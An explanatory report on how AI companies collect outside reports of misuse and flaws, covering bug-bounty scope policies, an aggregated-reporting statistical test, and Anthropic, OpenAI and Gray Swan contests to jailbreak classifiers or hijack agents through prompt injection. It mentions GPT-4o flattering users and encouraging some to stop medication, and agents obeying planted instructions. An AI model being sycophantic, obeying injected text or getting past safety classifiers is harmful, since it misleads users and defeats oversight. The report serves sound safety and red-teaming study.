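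There is only limited evidence that outsiders find types of flaw that in-house testing misses. A direct test would compare a full list of the flaws the developer knew about at release with those outsiders found afterwards, but developers seldom publish such a list. Contests to break safeguards don't replace this comparison, because the organisers usually specify the forbidden results and entrants look for ways to produce them. Most of the remaining evidence is individual cases.

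The best-known case of users discovering a problem that developers missed involved a failure of the model, not misuse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and users began to complain that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem that the company failed to identify beforehand and that users made impossible to ignore.

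The tip about the radio station is better evidence about misuse. Its senders found someone who used Claude while they were following Wagner's media network, not testing Claude for flaws. OpenAI, which sent the Kenyan tip, was following repeat offenders. A bounty for reproducible model faults would not obviously attract either kind of information.

Journalists can also describe a misuse years before a developer finds it, without knowing which model is involved. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from the firm S2T, based on a brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a system that closely matched it, apparently for the same firm. Anthropic could see the pilot being built, but it could not confirm the later stages described in the brochure, such as infiltrating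 private chat groups.

Victims may notice the harm first but be unable to report it usefully, because they may not know which AI system was involved. The women whose photographs Grok altered could tell, because Grok posted the pictures publicly under its own name. Someone who loses money to a well-written message has no similar way to identify the system that wrote it.

These cases show that outsiders discover misuse that developers have missed, but they don't establish how often this happens or whether the developers would soon have found it themselves. They also suggest that useful outsiders often know about a particular crime, region or group but know little about AI.

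### Pooling many small reports

The GPT-4o complaints succeeded partly because the fault affected nearly everyone and screenshots of a chatbot praising a terrible idea were entertaining and easy to share. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious faults affect a small group and would never go viral. They propose aggregated individual reporting. People report bad experiences with a particular system, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in them trigger action.

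A bug bounty normally handles each report separately, and Clio analyses conversations whether or not anyone has complained. The proposal most closely resembles the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, where one report of a heart problem proves little, but an unusually high number for one vaccine prompts an investigation. Dai and colleagues knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

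Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out a statistical test for whether some group suffers more than its share of harm. Let μ₀ be the group's share of all users and μ its share of the reports. The ratio of the two is the product of two things:

μ/μ₀ = (the group's risk of harm ÷ the average risk) × (its reports per case of harm ÷ the average number)

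A group may be over-represented in the reports because its members are harmed more often or because they are more likely to report harm. The organisers therefore assume that members are at most *b* times as likely as average to report a harm they suffer. If the test shows that μ is at least β times μ₀, the group's risk of harm must then be at least β/*b* times the average.

The test must also allow for chance, and for the fact that the organisers check again after every report. In one version, they flag a group after *t* reports if the number from that group reaches

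*t*βμ₀ + ½√(2.07 *t* ln(*m*(2 + log₂ *t*)²/α))

Here *m* is the number of groups being monitored and α is the accepted chance of ever raising a false alarm. The first term is the number of reports expected from a group over-represented by exactly β. The second allows for random variation.

Suppose a company offers an AI agent that handles email, and it collects reports of the agent obeying instructions from strangers. The company monitors ten languages and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. One user in ten writes in Portuguese. The company sets β at 1.5 and assumes that Portuguese speakers file at most 1.25 times as many reports per case as users in general.

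After 100 reports, 28 have come from Portuguese speakers. That is nearly three times their share of users, but it is below the threshold of 38, so the company cannot yet rule out chance. After 400 reports, the count is 110, which is almost the same proportion but above the new threshold of 106. The company can now conclude that Portuguese speakers run at least 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times the average risk, and has reason to check whether its defences work properly in Portuguese.

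The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed limit. If Portuguese speakers might file up to twice as many reports per case, the guaranteed minimum for their risk falls to 1.5/2 = 0.75 times the average, so the reports are not evidence of extra harm. Determining which limit is right requires evidence beyond the reports.

Dai and colleagues ran several versions of the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and on β. It would have raised an alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021. But the researchers already knew to search for myocarditis, which doctors had noticed in individual patients, so the test only identified who was at risk.

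This is a serious restriction for misuse, because the harm is often hard to name. Dai and colleagues include another option in their proposal, which is to sort free-text complaints into clusters and look for anything unexpected, but organisers would then lose the statistical guarantee. People who misuse a product won't report themselves, so the reports have to come from those affected, who may not use the product or know that it exists.

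Dai and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. People may not bother to report, or may flood the system with false complaints. A company that runs its own scheme can ignore the results or keep them private, while an independent body has less information and may run out of money. They suggest studying these problems in a working scheme, which is reasonable but leaves the method untested on AI misuse.

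### Which incidents become public

Public databases also show what developers' defences have missed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compares 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database with the types of flaw that AI companies mention in their disclosure policies. The database collects reports from journalists, researchers and the public. The incidents ran to the end of 2024 and involved 47 AI companies.

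Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 25%, misinformation for 15% and privacy breaches for 11%. The policies focused on technical flaws, such as unauthorised data access and model theft. Some large companies gave much attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), though each accounted for under 10% of incidents.

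Content safety is the largest category of public incidents in Piao and colleagues' data, though not the majority they describe: discrimination, toxicity and misinformation add up to 41%, and another count in the paper gives 47%. Only 5% of the companies they studied accept reports about such content, so a member of the public who comes across one of these harms will find few companies that invite a report about it.

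The incidents are a poor guide to how common each harm is. The database relies heavily on news coverage and public submissions, so it is more likely to include visible and newsworthy harms. Piao and colleagues note that misinformation is designed to attract attention, while a company may quietly fix a technical flaw or never detect the attacker. Technical attacks could therefore be much more common than the database suggests. Many entries also describe failures rather than misuse.

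## Which flaws AI companies accept reports about

Piao and colleagues studied the policies of 264 AI companies through August 2025 and found that only 5% accept reports about harmful content.

### The policies of 264 companies

Many firms call themselves AI companies for marketing reasons, so Piao and colleagues drew their sample from product lists that the market-research firm Gartner keeps for business customers. They used nine AI categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms, and counted each company once. They left out firms that only sell AI consulting or put a chatbot on their website. The sample includes the largest developers but may not represent small firms that add a purchased model to a niche product. A preliminary look suggested that such firms had not yet addressed AI flaws in their policies, so the industry as a whole may do worse than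 the sample.

The researchers looked for each company's flaw-reporting policy by checking bounty platforms, search engines, the company's own site and the standard file where websites list a security contact. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 companies (36%), not even an email address. They may have missed some reporting channels, but someone with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. About 40% of the companies paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave only a contact address.

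Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though 48% of model providers did. Piao and colleagues found 140 statements in these policies that put a particular type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives the counts for some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a secret model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
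| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The first row covers flaws that a policy describes by their effect, such as one customer reading another's data, regardless of the technique used. The study gives 17% for hallucination in one place and 14% in another, but one in seven is 14%.

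These counts are small, and a company with a detailed policy can account for several of them. If one more of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks accepted reports about them, the share would rise from 27% to 36%. The gap between 29 of 32 and 3 of 11 is still too large to be due to one or two policies.

The wording of a report may therefore affect whether a company accepts it. For example, a report about the AI agent that forwarded a woman's bank statements to a stranger could describe the flaw as a prompt injection, which 10 of 14 policies accept, or as unauthorised access to a customer's data, which all nine policies that mention it accept.

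Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies at least tell people where to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explain which flaws they want reported and give researchers some help with testing. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaw types to an ordinary security policy with little explanation. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, direct people to a separate channel that pays nothing.

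The 115 "silent" companies have a policy or contact address but do not mention AI. One of them, the coding assistant maker Cursor, has patched prompt-injection flaws, so a silent company does not always refuse reports about AI flaws.

The third profile's name, "restrictive", is misleading because only seven of its 103 companies explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, describes its refusal as temporary. Overall, about four companies in five have published no position on AI flaws.

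### The reasons for refusing a report

Eight companies exclude flaws that have no demonstrable impact. The work-management company Asana, for example, rejects bugs with "no measurable security impact". Such a rule is reasonable if a chatbot has only said something rude, but it also excludes a lot of misuse. When Grok edited photographs of women to show them in bikinis, it harmed the women without any security breach, such as stolen data or a hijacked account.

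Google excludes jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that this makes it hard for the company to assess the impact of jailbreaks, though they accept that jailbreaks do real damage. If a man coaxes a model into insulting him, the harm probably goes no further. But the group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket software was also working in its own sessions. Most misuse harms someone outside the session, so where the text appears is a poor guide to the harm.

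Five companies exclude flaws that nobody can reliably reproduce. According to Brown and Jaycox, when an attack fails, the staff checking the report cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, staff who made 50 attempts would miss the flaw 61% of the time, and they would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A company can automate 300 attempts on its own model, and an attacker can keep trying too. But more attempts won't help if the company has changed the model since the researcher tested it.

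Two companies exclude problems because they cannot patch them. Brown and Jaycox similarly argue that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that blocking one wording leaves the others. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it struggles to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same discovery. That is a good reason not to pay for every wording, but some problems with a model's behaviour have a specific remedy. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. Often nobody knows whether a remedy exists until someone investigates the report.

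Piao and colleagues took their title from the last reason, that abuse risks are often inherent to product features. They present it as an argument for keeping harmful content out of scope. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, however, uses the phrase to introduce a programme that pays for reports of abuse. Google gives the example of an app that lets people check which of their contacts use it. A spammer could look up huge numbers of contacts to build a database of targets. Removing the feature would hurt honest users, so Google wants a limit on lookups and treats the missing limit as the flaw. The same reasoning would support accepting a report that one account can write four hundred payment reminders from a bank overnight.

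### OpenAI's safety bounty

OpenAI at first took a much narrower view of what a bounty should cover. A day after its security bounty opened in April 2023, outsiders had found 14 vulnerabilities, for an average payment of $1,287.50 (Fortune, 2023). By July 2024, OpenAI had admitted in the programme's rules that "we can't predict every way people will use or misuse our technology". The next paragraph of the rules excluded reports about the model's behaviour because they did not concern separate bugs that could be fixed directly. People could send those reports through a form, but OpenAI did not pay for them.

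The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 pays for some of what the older rules excluded. It lists three categories:

- **Agents.** The main case is a prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. OpenAI also accepts cases where an agent performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else that could plausibly cause material harm.
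- **Proprietary information.** This covers flaws that reveal OpenAI's secrets, including answers that disclose confidential details about how a model reasons.
- **Accounts and the platform.** This covers ways to get around controls on automation, suspensions and bans.

Only the first category mainly protects users. The second protects the company, and the third indirectly helps prevent misuse, because banning a scammer achieves little if the scammer can evade the ban.

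OpenAI requires a reported hijack to work at least half of the time, but its announcement does not specify the number of attempts, which matters near the threshold. If staff tried an attack ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail 38% of the time, and one that works one time in three would pass 21% of the time. The threshold is also a poor measure of danger, because the weaker attack would hijack more than 3,000 agents if an attacker sent it to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail.

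OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, which it leaves to private campaigns, and ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Its examples of the latter are rude language and information that is easy to find with a search engine.

OpenAI may pay for flaws outside the list, case by case, if they provide a direct path to user harm and the researcher can identify specific steps to fix them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the company will not reward requests for general product improvements. A researcher who discovered that an OpenAI image tool would undress strangers could propose refusing such edits as a specific fix, but might still have to argue that "user harm" includes harm to a woman who has never used the product.

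The tip about the radio station in Bangui would almost certainly earn nothing under the same rules, because the product had no fault to fix.

Rewards are also higher for security flaws. Researchers could earn up to $7,500 from the safety programme at its launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Since November 2026, an exceptional security finding has been worth up to $172,000 including bonuses, about 23 times as much.

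The comparison exaggerates the usual difference in rewards, because few findings are exceptional. Pogorelec gives the ordinary maximum for a critical security flaw in a core product as $30,000 before bonuses, four times the safety maximum. OpenAI may also have raised the safety rewards since March. A security flaw can expose many customers at once, which might justify a higher reward. But the difference gives researchers a clear financial reason to work on security instead of safety.

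Other companies mostly avoid such a split. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for traditional ones, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Google's AI programme

Google first handled AI flaws through its Abuse programme, which paid between $100 and $13,337 depending on the probability and impact of an attack. According to Brown and Jaycox, the programme began accepting reports about generative AI in October 2023, and in the first year it received more than 140 and paid over $50,000. About one in six led a product team to take protective measures.

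In October 2025 Google moved these flaws into a separate AI programme with a single reward table for abuse and security. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest standard reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini. An outstanding report can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest reward available for either abuse or security, so a researcher loses less than at OpenAI if Google classifies a flaw as abuse.

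The new programme still excludes jailbreaks and what Google calls alignment issues. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections as excluded, but the programme accepts attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data. Prompt injection can do both, so Google seems to judge an attack by its result and not its technique. If so, it would accept a report of planted text that makes Gemini delete someone's calendar, but not of text that only changes Gemini's tone.

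Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback tools inside its products, with details such as the model and the context. It argues that a reward programme is the wrong format for these reports. Researchers can therefore earn money by showing how an attacker could harm another Google user, but usually not by showing how a user could get Gemini to help harm a third party.

### Paying for what nobody has foreseen

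A developer that cannot foresee every misuse also cannot list in advance every kind of flaw it will need reports about. People who want payment will look mainly for the flaws on the list, and staff will close many reports of other flaws. The programme will then mostly collect new examples of misuse that the company had already thought of.

Companies have sometimes been slow to accept reports about a new type of flaw. In 2016, researchers published the first academic attack that copied a model through its public service. Piao and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft were the first companies to explicitly accept reports about such attacks, in 2023. But Asana invited reports about prompt injection in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made the problem widely known.

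Some companies have open-ended clauses that cover flaws they don't list. Since October 2023, Google has accepted reports of unlisted flaws in AI tools if they clearly qualify as security or abuse issues. Four of the nine most active companies in Piao and colleagues' study also invite reports about new or unknown types of flaw. But five of the 29 companies that rely on lists accept only well-known types.

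An unlisted flaw still has to meet the programme's general conditions, and these can exclude the cases that the clause should catch. Under its Abuse programme, Google ruled out harmful uses of an AI product that were "already possible with other tools". Apps that undress people in photographs existed for years before Grok did it. If a Google product had developed the same problem, a reviewer could have rejected the report on this ground, even if the product made the abuse free, instant and public. Much of the misuse that surprises developers is a familiar kind of abuse carried out by a new method or on a new scale, so this condition could exclude a large part of it.

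The finder of an unlisted flaw also runs a greater risk of not being paid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valid report pays $5,000, and that reviewers accept half of the reports about listed flaws but only a tenth of those about unlisted ones. The same work then earns an average of $2,500 on a listed flaw and $500 on an unlisted one. An open clause may be enough to get someone to report a flaw they have already stumbled on, but it gives people little reason to go looking for one.

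The case for unpaid channels is stronger when people report flaws for reasons other than money. The project following the Wagner Group sent its tip to Anthropic without a bounty, and users complained about GPT-4o for free. But an unpaid channel does not pay for weeks of careful testing, and outsiders can rarely tell what happens to their reports. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in rewards across all its programmes but does not separate listed from unlisted flaws or count the reports that arrived through product feedback. The reply is plausible, but there is little public evidence to test it against.

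Companies also revise their lists. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025, and more than half concerned scope or the types of flaw that qualify. OpenAI made a large change between 2024 and 2026. A company can add a misuse to its list after someone discovers it, but the first person to discover it may have to be a journalist, a victim or an unpaid researcher.

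A company could drop the list and accept reports about any flaw, but someone would have to read them all. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped taking reports about product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme because automated submissions had risen sharply and many were invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Those reports concerned ordinary software, and a narrower list would not have kept them all out, since an AI tool can invent a bug of any listed type. The case still shows that a company can receive more reports than it can review even when the rules are familiar, and reports about misuse usually take more judgement.

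### Testing a model against its documentation

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024, where 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so they did not need a list of flaws. They set out that intent and scope in a model card, a public document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs.

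They deliberately made the card too ambitious by presenting OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model. A separate filter called WildGuard was supposed to stop harmful uses. Participants could therefore report any harmful use that got past the filter, even if nobody had named it beforehand. They could also report harmless requests that the model handled worse than the card described.

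A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes judged whether the problem in each report was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts that had gone well. Over two days, participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The commonest problem was that a participant had shown one bad answer of a familiar type. A language model will sometimes fail, so one failure does not contradict a card that never promised perfection. The panel wanted evidence of a systematic weakness. (Google draws a similar line in its Abuse programme: a technique for inflating ratings on Google Maps qualifies, but a single business with fake reviews does not.)

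Many participants came from computer security, where one working attack is normally enough, and the stricter standard frustrated them. During the first day the panel added $50 rewards for interesting single prompts and kept $500 rewards for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer was annoyed by both the original standard and the later change, but learned to build a broader case and finished with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

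A participant with a background in policy research noticed that the card implied support for legal advice, although the Allen Institute had ruled this out in another document that participants had not seen. OLMo gave legal advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and amended the card to exclude legal advice. The definition had worked as intended, because the participant could report bad legal advice even though nobody had listed it as a flaw. But the new wording helps only people who read the card and follow it.

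While checking reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo could fail to follow that instruction. This specific fault had made the system more vulnerable to jailbreaks and could be repaired, although many companies reject jailbreak reports as unfixable.

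Although the definition was broad, the vast majority of reports challenged the claims about filtering harmful content, probably because DEF CON attracts people who enjoy getting past controls. McGregor and colleagues expect a wider public to send more varied reports, which would need more specialised reviewers. Even at this event, the panel had to consult legal experts and work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. It also spent much of its time helping participants in person, and the organisers doubt that the event would have succeeded without this help.

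A company that adopted this definition could reduce its flaw count by promising less. McGregor and colleagues distinguish between denylisting, where a company permits every use except those it has found unsafe, and allowlisting, where it names the permitted uses and forbids all others. An allowlist gives customers clearer information, but a short one leaves outsiders with fewer claims to test. The researchers suggest combining the two. They also recommend that a company unable to judge reports about some use consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. The developer of a general-purpose model would then lose some of the generality it sells.

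## What paid contests to break safeguards have found

Most public bounties exclude jailbreaks, but Anthropic pays up to $35,000 and OpenAI pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to reveal dangerous knowledge in a field the company has named, usually biology. These contests are easier to judge than an open-ended bounty because the organisers decide beforehand which answers the model must not give.

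### Why companies want universal jailbreaks

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind Anthropic's contests. Someone with no scientific training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon would need help with nearly every step of a long process. The help would have to be detailed, and also reliable, because a novice cannot spot mistakes. A jailbreak that works on one question helps with one step, while a universal jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards.

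They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester's record. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, because an attacker who succeeds at one step may find the next one easier, and can fill gaps from a textbook or another company's model.

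The argument is weaker for computer security, where a single answer can reveal a serious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that treats breadth as one of four factors. Reviewers can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single result is dangerous enough.

### How the scoring works

The organisers give participants a fixed set of forbidden questions, and a participant wins by getting the model to answer all of them with one method. To tell a dangerous answer from a vague one, Anthropic puts the same questions to a model without safeguards and uses its answers to write a checklist for each question. A participant's answer passes if it scores at least half the unguarded model's average for that question.

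The results depend heavily on which questions are chosen. In Anthropic's first test, over 30 reports included a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest.

### Anthropic's first two tests

The contests tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic trains these on examples of harmless and harmful conversations, which a language model writes based on a list of rules about what is allowed. In the first version, one classifier screened the user's request, and another read the model's answer as it was being written and could cut it off.

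Anthropic announced the first test in the summer of 2024 and ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They sent in 113 reports. None had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

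The company usually describes this as more than 3,000 hours of testing. Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so 3,000 is a cautious figure.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. One report seemed at first to have won, but it relied on a programming error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifier itself had worked, although a real attacker could have used either kind of failure.

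Anthropic then built a more practical version, which refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. From 3 to 10 February 2025, the company let the public attack a demonstration built around eight questions about chemical weapons. The demonstration was presumably closer to the practical version than to the prototype, but the company gave no refusal rate for it.

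The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task. That count may leave out people who failed the first question, since 339 is also the number who passed it. For five days nobody passed all eight levels, and then four teams did. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one team used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that was borderline universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, but it rewarded all four teams, paying $55,000 in total.

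The demonstration was easier to break than a real service in two ways. An automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

### What a contest without a winner proves

By the 3/*n* rule, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours, so the break in February did not contradict the first result. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the demonstration, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would have been e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%. Over 4,720 hours, the best estimate of the time spent testing the prototype, the chance would have been 28%. The prototype was probably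 harder to break, given how much it refused, but the two contests alone don't establish this.

One success is also too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for one success in 3,700 hours runs from about one success per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

These calculations treat every hour of testing as equally useful, which is unrealistic. The winners of the demonstration had at most a week, and most of the 3,700 hours came from people who did not succeed. A company worried about a skilled attacker should pay more attention to how long the best participants needed than to the total hours. An attacker also has no deadline, and can share a successful method with people who could not have found it themselves.

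A contest without a winner shows that the participants failed to break a system with the time, questions and rewards they had. This is useful evidence, especially if the participants are skilled and the reward is high, but it cannot show that no method exists. The result also applies only where the safeguard is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges. A contest to break the classifiers could not have revealed that gap.

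### Stronger and cheaper classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2025) limited this round to invited researchers so it could give them prompt feedback. When the round ended, it moved them to a continuing programme on the new Claude Opus 4. Its announcement gives no results.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) probably includes some of the results, as it describes tests on the same model, though it does not name the round. Testers found four universal jailbreaks and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, which is a long time for a hobbyist but less than a full-time working week.

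The older classifiers could miss harm that was visible only when the question and answer were read together, so Anthropic developed an "exchange classifier" that reads both. It cost 50% more to run, so the researchers added a cheaper first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

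| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

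A high-risk jailbreak gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions, and a universal jailbreak gets passing answers to all eight. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the contest missed weaknesses that other people could find, despite more than half a million attempts.

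Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final version in about 1,736 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours, a weaker guarantee than the prototype's. If the final version had been as easy to break per attempt as the older classifiers, testers would still have had a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The high-risk jailbreaks are slightly better evidence that the final version was harder to break. At the older rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

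Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between rounds, so the contest figures don't prove that the final version is stronger, though it probably is. The savings in computation are better established because Anthropic could measure them on ordinary traffic. It puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, another bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the safeguards on a narrow cybersecurity task. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model, then repaired the safeguard. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies the jailbreak as minor and says that nobody had found a universal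 one by 30 June. The bounty had not uncovered the narrower jailbreak that led to the suspension.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series of bounties but published fewer details. The first opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, 2025). It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the agent to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that got it to answer them using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the same prizes, and testing began on 16 September.

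The third bounty, in April 2026, covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop application. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the set to five biology questions and again offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It no longer listed a separate prize for jailbreaks that used several prompts, though OpenAI could reward partial successes. The winning prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

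On 9 July, before that round ended, OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. The programme began with GPT-5.6 and will move on to later models.

OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of these bounties. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it doubled the reward because nobody had won, because somebody had, or because it wanted to attract better researchers. They also cannot apply the 3/*n* rule, because they don't know the hours of testing or the number of successes.

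The rules also make the test narrower than the real danger, because an attacker could use a different prompt for each question or accept that moderation will close a few accounts. Sharma and colleagues allowed for the use of different prompts by combining all the reports from each participant, but the best participant still got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions.

### Contests on AI agents

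The security company Gray Swan runs public contests with broader targets. In spring 2025 it invited people to make 22 models, acting as agents, carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, about one in 29, and paid $171,800 in prizes. This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's because a success required only one harmful action, not a method that worked across the whole set. But it suggests that a contest for universal jailbreaks can have very few winners while single failures remain common.

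A later contest tested whether a prompt injection could hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks and succeeded against all 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a paper on the contest with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, calls such competitions "a unique way to assess" how well current systems withstand attack.

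In October 2026 Gray Swan began its largest contest so far, also on prompt injection, with $300,000 in prizes and sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to do this work because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The most successful participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If fewer people can take part, a contest without a winner is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, since the missing participants may include those who would have broken them.

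### Secrecy, invitations and pay

The biology programmes admit only people the company has approved. For its first test, Anthropic selected applicants by experience, available time and evidence of ethical judgement. This keeps out some people who want the dangerous answers, but it may also exclude a talented amateur like the lawyer from Melbourne. Participants in the public demonstration in February 2025 found a universal jailbreak, and those in the invitation-only test had not, but the systems were different, so open entry may not have been the reason.

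Participants must also agree to secrecy. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids them to disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. They also cannot reveal the questions or details of the classifiers. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

There are good reasons to keep much of this secret. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and it may work on other companies' models. The test questions could reveal which knowledge a weapon-maker lacks. The case for secrecy is weaker once a flaw is fixed, though a variation on the old method may still work. These reasons don't apply to the number of participants, hours and successes. Anthropic published those figures for its first two tests without putting anyone at risk, and a company that withholds them mainly protects itself from embarrassment.

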